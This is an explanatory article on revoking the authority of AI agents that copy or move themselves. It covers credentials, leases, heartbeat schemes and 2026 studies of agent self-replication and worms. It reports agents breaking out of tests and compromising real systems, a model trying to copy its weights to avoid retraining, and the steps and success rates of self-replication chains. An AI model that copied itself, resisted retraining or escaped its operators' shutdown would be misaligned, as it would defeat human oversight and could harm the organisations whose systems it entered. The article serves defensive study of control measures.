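# Revoking Authority from AI Agents That Have Copied or Moved Themselves

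## What it means to revoke an agent's authority

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through other services. It might read a mailbox, place an order or change a database. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*. Revoking the agent's authority means withdrawing the principal's permission, so that the services the agent deals with stop accepting its requests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that revocation is also how a principal ends the agency relationship at common law. Revoking authority is routine administration when the agent is one program on one machine. It is harder once somebody has copied the agent or the agent has copied itself, and harder still when a copy has money to spend or runs on a machine outside the principal's control.

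Services recognise an agent by its *credentials*, the tokens, keys or certificates it presents with a request. The *verifier* is the service that checks a credential before carrying out the request. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, South (2025) says the verifier has to decide whether this agent may take this action, for this principal, now. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a credential designed for this check. The user signs a token that refers to separate records identifying the user and the agent. The token also carries conditions, such as an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it. Payment schemes for agents work similarly. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as *Provable Authority* (2026) describes it, expresses the buyer's consent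 as a signed mandate covering the contents of a transaction.

South reports that AI agents often act indistinguishably from their users. A verifier that cannot tell an agent from its user cannot refuse the agent while still serving the user. *Delegation Rights* (2026) therefore requires that users be able to end an agent's authority and keep the underlying account. *AI Identity* (2026) describes tokens that name the user and the agent in separate fields, which can help the verifier tell them apart.

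### Authority and ability

An agent's *delegated authority* is the set of actions that others will accept from it because a principal granted it the power to take them. Its *ability* is what it can do whether or not anyone accepts its authority, such as run, compute and send messages. Revocation removes the agent's delegated authority but does not by itself change its ability.

An agent's authority can shrink without any change to the agent itself. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose developers tested it under certain assumptions about market volatility. When a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the control system cuts the agent back from live trading to making recommendations. The agent keeps the same model, strategy and credentials, but the trading gateway changes what it lets through.

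An agent can also have the ability to act in a place where it has no authority. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 some 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had granted them any authority there, so there was none to revoke. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

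Authority can also outlast the program that used it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, construct a case in which an agent reserves something at a provider and leaves a message in a queue. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the process exit. The revocation appears to have worked, but the queue has already accepted the message, and a worker on another machine can still turn the reservation into a finished transaction. In their tests, a late action like this went through in both runs that only cancelled the task and in the one run that only retired the authority at its source. It failed in the two runs that also blocked it at the service where it would take effect. These were small simulations designed to demonstrate the problem, so they show that it can happen but not how often.

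A *mediated action* takes effect only after a verifier outside the agent approves it. Placing an order through a supplier's ordering system is a mediated action, but comparing prices on the agent's own server isn't. An agent that has lost its authority can't complete a mediated action, however capable it is, provided that the verifier checks its authority at the time, which verifiers often don't do. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, describes systems that check authority only when a session begins, so revoking it during the session has no effect on that session. The draft also treats some race between a request and the revocation of the agent's authority as unavoidable, even in a well-designed system.

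### What a running agent depends on

Every way of stopping an agent from outside works by cutting off something the agent needs and somebody else controls: a verifier's acceptance, a model, computing power or money.

Perez points out that a language model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the program that holds the mail account sends the email. A model's written refusal to shut down therefore has no effect until a program executes it. That program is conventional software, which people can stop by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. This is reassuring when the principal knows the agent's accounts and connections, but much less so when a copy is on a server the principal has never heard of.

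Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model's output, the program's interfaces to tools and services, the server running the program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different parties typically control these places, from the model provider to the electricity company, and a halt at one leaves work going on at others. If the cloud operator shuts down the program's server, someone can start the program elsewhere. If the model provider stops responding, the program keeps running, and some tool calls have already been sent. For agents, the list should also include money, because servers and hosted models cost money, and an agent that relies on its principal to pay for them will eventually stop when the principal stops paying.

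A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers, and customers reach it through an account. The account key is a credential that the provider verifies. Revoking it takes away a program's ability to act as well as its authority, because the program needs the model to choose its next action. An *open-weight model* has public parameters (the "weights", the numbers that training produces), so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without an account that a provider could close.

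### Three things called a copy

People say an agent "has been copied" to describe three different events, and what the principal can still do depends on which one occurred.

A copied credential is data that does nothing until someone presents it to a verifier, which a person or a short script can do as well as an AI can. A copied agent program can carry on the work, but if it calls a hosted model, it still needs an account with the model's provider. A copied set of model weights needs no provider, and if the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights without having to steal them.

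| What someone copies | Verifier's acceptance | Model | Computing power | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A credential | Needed for every use | Not needed | Next to none | Next to none |
| An agent program that calls a hosted model | Needed for mediated actions | Needed, through an account with the provider | An ordinary server | Server rent and model fees |
| Model weights, with a program to run them | Needed for mediated actions | Comes with the copy | Hardware powerful enough for the model | The cost of that hardware |

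The verifier's column is the only one without a gap, because any kind of copy must pass a verifier's check to act in the principal's name.

Whether a copy has the original agent's authority depends on how the credentials work. Ordinary tokens and keys work for whoever holds them, so copying an agent's files also copies its authority by default. *AI Identity* describes arrangements in which the agent never holds the raw credential, so a thief who takes its files gets nothing usable. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) goes further and describes a scheme that records a program's content separately from its authority, so that an identical program started a second time has no authority until the system assigns it some. This guarantee covers only actions that pass through the services taking part in the scheme.

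### The purchasing agent

A single example will serve for comparing the different controls. A firm runs an agent that buys supplies. The agent has:

- an access token, valid for ten minutes, which the suppliers' ordering systems accept;
- a longer-lived secret, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one runs out;
- a signing key, with which it signs orders so that suppliers can check where they came from;
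- an account with the provider of a hosted model;
- a rented server, on which its program runs;
- a wallet holding $5,000, which it can spend without asking anyone at the firm.

At 11:00 a copy of the program starts up on a server at another provider. It has the original's files, including the token, the secret, the signing key and the key to the wallet. It runs an open-weight model, so it doesn't need the firm's model account. Nobody at the firm knows about the copy, and none of the firm's systems has a record of it. An attacker, a careless employee or the agent itself may have made it, though whether today's agents can copy themselves this way has to be determined by testing. At 12:00 the firm decides to revoke the agent's authority.

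A different model, perhaps a weaker one, now chooses the copy's actions, because the hosted model's weights never left their provider. The suppliers' systems check tokens and signatures, not which model placed the order. Between 11:00 and noon they therefore accept the copy's orders just as they accept the original's, although the firm never granted the copy any authority.

This is what the firm can reach at noon, leaving aside how each withdrawal works and how long it takes:

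| What the firm withdraws | Who has to act | Effect on the original | Effect on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, secret and signing key | The service that issues the tokens, and the suppliers | Suppliers refuse its orders | Suppliers refuse its orders, because it presents the same credentials |
| Hosted-model account | The model provider | It has no model | None |
| Rented server | The firm's cloud provider | The program stops | None |
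| Money in the wallet | Anyone besides the agent who can move or block the money | It loses what is left | It loses what is left, but keeps anything it has already moved |

The copy's own server is not in the table. The firm isn't the customer there, so it has no account to close, and it may not even know which provider to contact.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted. To cancel the request, the firm needs the cooperation of the service carrying it out. If the copy ordered forty printers at 11:30 and the firm revoked its credential at noon, the firm still has to talk to the printer supplier. If the copy had already sent someone the firm's price list, revoking the credential would not retrieve it.

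If everything in the table works, the original is off and the copy can no longer buy from any supplier that checks its authority. But the copy is still running, and it can email a supplier's sales desk and claim to be the firm. Whether that succeeds depends largely on whether the clerk who reads the email checks the claim. Revocation has no effect at a supplier that takes orders without checking, because that supplier isn't a verifier.

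### Copying, moving and independent funds

The principal lost control of the copy in the example in several ways at once. Each can happen without the others, and each takes away a different means of controlling the agent.

*Copying* means that another instance starts while the original keeps running. The principal can no longer stop the agent by stopping one process, but may lose nothing else. If the second instance had started on the firm's own rented server and used the firm's own model account, closing the server and model accounts would have stopped both instances. If the system that grants authority has recorded the new instance, it is a *registered copy*, and the firm at least knows what to revoke. If the system has not recorded it, as in the example, it is an *unregistered copy*. Something similar can happen without copying any files. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)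 describes a supervisor agent that has launched sub-agents, which keep running unseen after someone terminates the supervisor.

More instances can also mean more authority than the principal intended. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent hands the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one, and together they can buy two without either exceeding its limit. The wallet is different because two programs with the same key are still spending the same $5,000.

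*Moving* means the agent continues running at a provider outside the principal's control. Moving does not require a second instance. The agent depends on computing power as much as before, but the party that can shut that power off no longer takes instructions from the principal. If the agent still called the firm's hosted model after moving, it would stop choosing actions when the firm closed the account. The copy in the example avoids this only because it runs an open-weight model.

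*Independent funds* are money or crypto-assets that an agent can spend without the principal's approval. The wallet already met that definition before 11:00, when nothing had been copied or moved, but it hardly mattered then for stopping the agent because the firm could have switched off its own server whatever the balance. The wallet matters at the other provider, where the firm can't end the server rental. The copy can use the wallet's key to pay for the rental, so the firm can't count on an unpaid bill to stop the copy.

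## How agents copy or move themselves, and what tests have shown

The copy of the purchasing agent needed to reach a server, run programs there and use a model that worked on that server's hardware. To spread further, it would have had to repeat all three steps from its new location. Researchers first tested these steps one at a time, and in 2026 several groups tested them in sequence.

An agent can reach a new machine by renting it, as the copy with the $5,000 wallet could, or by breaking into it. The 2026 tests mostly involve breaking in, as a *worm* does. Once a worm is running on one machine, it looks for others it can get into and installs itself there, with nobody directing it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional worms such as WannaCry attack weaknesses chosen in advance, so patching those weaknesses stops them.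 An AI agent could look for a different weakness on each machine.

The amount of data an agent must copy to replicate itself varies a lot. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that calls a language model. Such an agent is easy to copy, whereas model weights can take up more than 100 gigabytes. Most of the tests involve copying weights.

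### From single skills to complete runs

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting model weights off their owner's systems, setting up a copy on new hardware, and staying there for a long time. AISI reported that the models of the time did well at obtaining computing power, such as by using cloud providers' interfaces, but struggled to set up copies and keep their access. Black and colleagues concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving rapidly.

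AISI also cautioned that a model could pass every component task and still fail at the whole. One reason is that an agent with an 80% chance of success at each of four independent stages has only a 41% chance of completing all four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but the scoring was generous because it counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeds about once in fifteen attempts would score about 50%.

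*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a later AISI result, in which measured self-replication capability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The paper's own study, done at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the stages in sequence. The researchers placed an agent on one machine and gave it the address of another, which ran a web application with a single, easily exploited weakness. The agent had to find the weakness, take control of the second machine, install a language model and the agent program on it, and get the model to answer.

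Guan and colleagues released an AI worm into a test network of servers, workstations and household devices, which Scientific American describes as an isolated virtual environment. The worm ran an open-weight model on captured machines with powerful enough graphics processors. Weaker machines sent their queries to the stronger ones, according to an overview by the researchers' group, the CleverHans Lab.

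In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report for Anthropic published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether cheap household electronics could do the same job. They tested hardware set-up and spreading through a network in separate experiments.

| Study | What the researchers supplied | What they left to the agent | Model installed on the new machine |
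|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues | The target's address, an easy weakness, suitable hardware | Breaking in, copying, getting the model to answer | An open-weight Qwen model |
| Guan and colleagues | A virtual network, helper tools for copying | Finding weaknesses, getting in, spreading | An open-weight model, on the stronger machines only |
| Zhou and Freeman, network experiment | Eight machines left open, a separate server for the agent's own model | Moving between machines, installing a model | Llama 3.1 8B, far smaller than the agent's own model |

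### Getting in

These tests are least informative about how well agents break into other machines. Claude Opus 4, the oldest Claude model that Air and colleagues tried, took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, so the test can't show whether newer models have improved. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets had no firewall, no intrusion detection and no limit on repeated requests. The applications also contained login details for the machines they ran on, which real applications rarely do.

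Guan and colleagues' worm met more resistance. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives its success rates as about 80% at finding a weakness, 53% at getting in and 88% at copying itself, the last with the help of ready-made tools. In Zhou and Freeman's network there was nothing to break, because they had deliberately left every machine open. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who studies networks of hijacked devices, considered the entry step trivial, according to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*

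### Getting a model to work

Installing a working model on the captured machine is where Air and colleagues found rapid improvement. This is how far five of their models got:

| Model running the agent | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Left a working model there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 of 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 43 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 of 40 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
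| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 of 124 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months, from Anthropic's release of Opus 4 in May 2025 to its release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The improvement was all in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 moved the weights across in only 8 runs. Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 runs but seldom got the model to answer. OpenAI's models improved later. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never set up a working model, while GPT-5.4 did so in 12 of 36 runs.

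The Claude and GPT models are hosted and have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, instead of copying themselves. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can set up another developer's model on a machine it has just taken over. This is not strictly self-replication, but it matches the purchasing example, where the original ran on a hosted model and the copy on an open-weight one. The Qwen models did copy their own weights, and Qwen3.6-27B did so more often than the larger Qwen model.

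The percentages also leave out refusals. If a refusal counts as a failure, Opus 4.6 drops to 73%, GPT-5.4 drops from 33% to 15%, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B drops from 19% to 7%. Air and colleagues found the Qwen models' refusals inconsistent and easy to get around, so they would do little to stop someone who wants to build a worm. The lower figures matter more if the worry is an agent that starts copying itself while doing ordinary work.

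All of this took place on servers with expensive graphics processors, but Zhou and Freeman also tried more modest hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, got itself or another model answering on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they gave it, which ranged from small hobbyist boards and Macs to specialised AI processors. Zhou and Freeman also split a 26-billion-parameter model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly 1,000 words an hour. (A token here is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word, not an access token.)

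An agent processes a lot of text while working out how to configure an unfamiliar machine. Zhou and Freeman estimate that, at the speed of the TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on one new host, and the 26-billion-parameter model would take 71 to 150 hours. Conventional malware can start working within seconds on the kind of machine its maker expected.

### Repeating the process

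For a copy to spread, it has to do everything its predecessor did. Air and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.6-27B on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave the agent on the Canadian machine one instruction and didn't intervene again. The other three machines each had a different weakness. The agent broke into the American machine, installed its own weights and program there, passed on the instruction and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did the same to the Indian one. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment, while the last copy was still working.

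This was a single chain, so it shows that repeated copying is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed. The researchers had also placed each copy's next target at a known address. In repeated laboratory runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, again without refusals. At those rates, an agent with one attempt at each machine would get through all three about once in a thousand tries. A real worm could try again, or try many machines at once.

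In Zhou and Freeman's network experiment, the agent ran on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. The machines were far too small to run GLM-5.2, so it stayed on its own server and installed Llama 3.1 8B on them. No other open-weight model in the experiment completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Smaller models could ask a larger one for help but couldn't make good use of that option.

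Tom's Hardware concludes that the study didn't show a small model replicating itself across consumer devices, which seems right. Switching off the GLM-5.2 server would presumably have stopped the spread, a weakness that a true self-replicator wouldn't have. The small models already installed could still have kept running.

Zhou and Freeman found that copies could leave notes for their successors, and that the successors then got better at setting up models. This is a modest kind of adaptation because the models themselves didn't change.

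Neither they nor Air and colleagues tested how long a copy survives once someone tries to remove it. RepliBench found in 2025 that staying in place was one of agents' weaknesses, and this may be the stage that matters most for revocation.

### The dispute over realism

Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the research was valuable but expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues concede that the targets were easy, but reply that hacking ability is advancing and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. This only partly answers his objection, because monitoring can also catch activity after a break-in.

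The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B come to about 119 gigabytes, and experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving so much data across a monitored network would probably look suspicious. One of them, Watkins, added that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't self-replicate for now because it needs too many resources. Tom's Hardware expects a model split among many cheap devices to be noticeable too, because it generates constant traffic.

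Air and colleagues reply that organisations working with AI often move large models around. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and they cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from a public site instead of transferring them from the previous machine. Zhou and Freeman note the same possibility and add that some hijacked devices could do without a model. These replies are convincing for a company that trains models, but less convincing for a firm whose accounting server has never run one, where a download of that size should stand out if anyone is monitoring the server.

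Suitable hardware is also scarce, which Air and colleagues name as the likely bottleneck. Few servers reachable from the internet have the right processors, and an agent would have to find ones it could break into. They didn't test whether an agent could find such servers, but they argue that capable models keep getting smaller. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one data-centre processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and it outperformed a model that needs two processors of a more powerful type.

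Household devices are plentiful but run models slowly. Zhou and Freeman calculated that a fleet as large as Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, would have about as much capacity as 40 Nvidia H100 processors when running the 26-billion-parameter model. Tom's Hardware found this unimpressive. Guan and colleagues' design is a compromise in which a few powerful machines run the model for many weak ones. Defenders would then need to find only the powerful machines to cut the rest off from the model.

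An agent can get around much of this by renting a server, since a paying customer can choose suitable hardware and a cloud provider has little reason to be surprised when someone installs a large model. But the agent has to open an account, and the provider may demand proof of identity that the agent doesn't have. The 2026 tests didn't include this obstacle because the researchers supplied the machines. AISI found that models were good at using a provider's website, but that doesn't show they can pass an identity check. A worm avoids the check because it doesn't open an account. An agent whose principal already has a cloud account might avoid it too, although the principal could then find the extra server on the bill and shut it down.

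Bailey objects for a different reason. He told Engadget that what Zhou and Freeman built is "not full propagation", because the model is spread over several devices and none receives a complete copy. He expects a real version to put a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Defenders can try to cut off a program that depends on such instructions. Bailey doesn't doubt that self-replicating models are coming, but he thinks they will mainly shift the costs of attack and defence, and will still find it hard to enter patched devices with good passwords.

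The timing is the weakest part of the Anthropic report. Zhou and Freeman project that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The projection uses an index of general capability, so it assumes that a small model with the same overall score could also complete the same long sequence of steps. Even if the projection is right, the TV boxes will be no faster. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI developers and governments, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considered the report an interesting technical paper with some "vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado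 Denver was more worried, because software spread over many devices may have no single place where anyone can stop it.

### Breaking out and lasting escape

News reports about "escaped" AI cover two different kinds of event. An agent *breaks out* when it gets past the limits of a test environment and acts on systems outside. In a *lasting escape*, a model would keep running on computers its developer doesn't control, even after the developer has shut down everything it can.

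Agents have broken out several times, including the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes other cases, in which Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models didn't have to defeat any barrier to get online. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests had left the connection open. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had exploited a previously unknown software flaw.

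Anthropic later found a fourth incident and searched about 481 million transcripts for more. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

These cases weaken the "soft jelly" objection as it applies to gaining access, since the organisations were real and hadn't been set up as easy targets. However, the models were strong hosted ones running without the extra safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions. Gaining access to a system also doesn't put a copy of Claude on it. As long as the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic can end the activity by stopping the run. Air and colleagues similarly note that no weights moved and nothing replicated in an earlier incident, when Claude Mythos Preview got out of its sandbox, the closed environment for testing it. But judging by the results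 for Opus 4.6, an agent with this kind of access could install an open-weight model that keeps working after the agent's developer has cut the agent off.

No lasting escape had been confirmed as of October 2026. Zhou and Freeman wrote that month, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", as quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that nobody yet knows how likely one is, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The lack of a confirmed case is only moderately reassuring, because Anthropic can search its own transcripts, but no developer has transcripts from an open-weight model running on a stranger's server.

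An agent that can replicate itself won't necessarily try to. In Air and colleagues' runs, a person had told the agent to copy a model. They report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. Models have tried to copy their weights in experiments that gave them a reason to. In one that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to take its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. Outside such experiments, it seems more likely for now that a person will deliberately release a self-copying agent than that an agent will start copying itself unprompted. That person can use an open-weight model whose safety training somebody has already removed.

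## Expiry and dead-man mechanisms

In the purchasing example, nobody at the firm knew about the copy, so nobody could order it to stop. If the copy's authority had been about to expire, no order would have been necessary. A *lease* is authority that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. A *dead-man mechanism* withdraws authority, or stops a system, when an expected signal (the *heartbeat*) fails to arrive. It is named after the handle a train driver has to keep holding for the train to move.

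### Leases

Leases began as a way to keep copies of files correct. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) considered workstations that save time by keeping copies of files from a central server. When a file changes, the server can notify the workstations that their copies are outdated, but the notice doesn't reach a machine that has crashed or lost its connection. Gray and Cheriton therefore gave each copy a time limit, such as ten seconds. Until the limit expires, the workstation may use its copy without asking the server, and the server lets nobody change the file without the workstation's approval. After that, the workstation must ask for an extension, which the server doesn't grant while a change is waiting.

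The server sets the length of the lease, and the holder decides when to request a renewal. If a network split prevents the server from reaching a holder, the server waits for the lease to expire before changing the file. This delays the change by a few seconds but keeps the holder from working with an outdated file. A principal who can't find an agent can similarly stop renewing its authority and wait for it to expire.

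The server and the lease holder each need a clock. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the holder keeps relying on a lease that has already ended on the server. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals. To be safe, the holder subtracts the message's delivery time and an allowance for clock differences from the full term.

Gray and Cheriton estimated from recorded file traffic that keeping copies of files correct with ten-second leases would take a tenth as many messages as checking at every use, and that longer leases would save little more.

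But Gray and Cheriton's design depends on the workstation's cooperation. Nothing forces a workstation to stop reading its copy when the lease ends, and they set aside most cases in which a machine breaks the rules instead of crashing. Relying on cooperation was reasonable for office workstations in 1989 but isn't for an agent that a stranger may have copied, so somebody other than the agent has to enforce the end of the lease.

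### Short-lived tokens and the secrets that renew them

An access token with an expiry time is a lease that the verifier enforces. When the purchasing agent presents its ten-minute token, the supplier checks the token's expiry time against its own clock. After that time, the supplier refuses the token from anyone, including a copy of the agent that the firm doesn't know about. Some website certificates are short-lived for the same reason.

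Access tokens usually last 15 to 60 minutes, according to Deochake's *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours giving each agent a permanent identity record and short-lived, narrow permissions, so that the firm can keep track of the agent as it gains and loses permissions.

The purchasing agent renews its token with its longer-lived secret so that a person does not have to log in every ten minutes. In OAuth, a widely used standard for access tokens, this secret is called the *refresh token*. The IETF, which publishes technical standards for the internet, explains in its 2025 security guidance for OAuth that the refresh token makes short-lived access tokens practical, but whoever steals it can obtain new access tokens and use everything the principal granted.

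The copy in the purchasing example has the secret, so when its token expires, at 11:10 at the latest, it obtains another and goes on ordering. Expiry alone does not stop it. The firm also has to tell the issuing service to stop accepting the secret, which it can do only if it knows something is wrong.

An issuer can detect a copy at renewal by using *rotation*, which the IETF describes as issuing a new refresh token at every renewal and cancelling the previous one. The original and the copy would both present the same refresh token at about 11:10. The issuer would accept the first request and then receive the cancelled token from the other program. It couldn't tell which program was legitimate, so it would cancel the current refresh token as well. The firm would have to authorise its own agent again, and the program that renewed first could use its new access token for up to ten more minutes.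 But the firm would have learned of the problem about 50 minutes before noon.

Rotation works because two programs try to use the same secret. If the agent had moved and the original were no longer running, the issuer would have seen an ordinary series of renewals. The alternative is to tie the secret to one installation of the program. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), for instance, ties short-lived tokens to a key in secure hardware, so a copy of the agent's files would not be enough to use the tokens.

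### How much a copy can do before expiry

Suppose someone copies an agent's credentials. The principal notices *D* seconds later and stops all renewal. At that moment the newest token has *L* seconds left, and the verifier may accept it for another *c* seconds to allow for clocks that disagree. No request can succeed more than *D* + *L* + *c* seconds after the copying. If at most *r* requests arrive each second, the number that succeed is at most

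*r* × (*D* + *L* + *c*).

The last two terms in the brackets make up the *revocation window*, the time between the decision to revoke and the moment the last verifier stops accepting the credential. Assume that the purchasing agent's copy makes 10 requests a second, that the firm takes 300 seconds to detect it, that the token has its full 600 seconds left, and that the suppliers allow no clock tolerance. The bound is 10 × (300 + 600 + 0) = 9,000 requests. The firm can vary the detection time and the token's lifetime:

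| Case | Time to detect | Remaining lifetime | Most requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm detects the copy in five minutes | 300 s | 600 s | 9,000 |
| The same, with one-minute tokens | 300 s | 60 s | 3,600 |
| The firm detects the copy at noon | 3,600 s | 600 s | 42,000 |
| The same, with one-minute tokens | 3,600 s | 60 s | 36,600 |

Shorter-lived tokens help a lot when detection is quick but hardly at all when it takes an hour. Deochake also treats detection as a separate delay that no credential scheme shortens.

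Detection aside, agents differ from people here in their speed. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates the number of possible unauthorised requests by multiplying the request rate by the token's lifetime. With a 60-second lifetime, a person making one request a second can make 60 unauthorised requests. An agent making 100 a second can make 6,000, and one making 10,000 a second can make 600,000. Parakhin's simulation reproduced the 6,000 exactly, as expected, because the simulated agent worked at a constant rate. A firm that has always considered a one-minute delay harmless may be judging by how quickly its employees make requests.

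Parakhin proposes a credential that expires after a set number of uses instead of a set time. With a limit of 50 uses, the fast simulated agent made 50 unauthorised requests instead of 6,000, but the limit requires a renewal every 50 requests. In a slower scenario with ten agents, the count limit allowed an average of 32 unauthorised requests, compared with 30 under a time limit. Parakhin concedes that an attacker could choose the 50 most damaging actions.

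Copying weakens both kinds of limit. The rate *r* is the total for everyone using the credential, so ten copies can do ten times the damage of one unless the verifier caps the requests it accepts on a single credential. A use limit has the same problem if each program counts its own uses, as in Parakhin's simulator, because ten copies with 50 uses each would have 500 in total. The issuer or the verifier therefore has to keep the count.

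The number of requests is also an imperfect measure of harm, since one of the 9,000 could be an order for forty printers. Zhu and Wang add that an agent may already have used its token to obtain a second one, which can stay valid after the first expires. Like revocation, expiry leaves queued jobs in place.

### Heartbeats

Deochake's scheme is for an agent that has started many sub-agents. When an operator shuts down the parent, the sub-agents can go on working until their tokens expire. The scheme makes each sub-agent's authority depend on a recent sign that the parent is still running:

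1. The parent derives a separate key for each sub-agent and issues it a credential tied to the parent's heartbeat key. The sub-agent never receives the parent's private keys.
2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs the number of the current ten-second period and sends this heartbeat to its sub-agents.
3. When a sub-agent wants to do something, the verifier sends it a random number. The sub-agent uses its own key to sign that number together with the latest heartbeat.
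4. The verifier compares the heartbeat's period with its own clock and refuses one that is more than three periods old. It then checks the parent's signature, the tie between the credential and that parent, and the sub-agent's signature.

For the last step, the verifier needs only a clock and the parent's public key, which it stored earlier, so the check works even when the network is down. To revoke every sub-agent at once, the parent stops signing heartbeats. The last heartbeat then expires within 40 seconds, plus any clock error.

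Deochake measured a window of 39.2 seconds and compared it with 3,600 seconds, which is the lifetime of a one-hour token and not a measurement. Deochake's claimed 90-fold improvement therefore depends on choosing an hour as the baseline. Against the purchasing agent's ten-minute token, the improvement would be 15-fold, and a 40-second token would do as well as the heartbeat if every agent could reach the issuer every 40 seconds. The heartbeat's real advantages are that a single one serves any number of sub-agents and that verifiers can work offline.

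Deochake also ran the scheme with five worker agents using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and settings that put the limit at 20 seconds. After Deochake killed the parent, workers with one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds, while workers that depended on heartbeats made 48 in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The one-hour tokens were still valid when the count ended, and at the same pace the workers would have made about 14,000 calls before the tokens expired. In a hierarchy of 49 agents, killing the one at the top cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

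If the firm sent heartbeats from its own server and the suppliers checked them, the firm could stop sending them at noon, and by 12:00:40 the suppliers would refuse both the purchasing agent and the copy. The firm wouldn't have to know the copy existed, but it would lose its legitimate agent's service until it issued new credentials.

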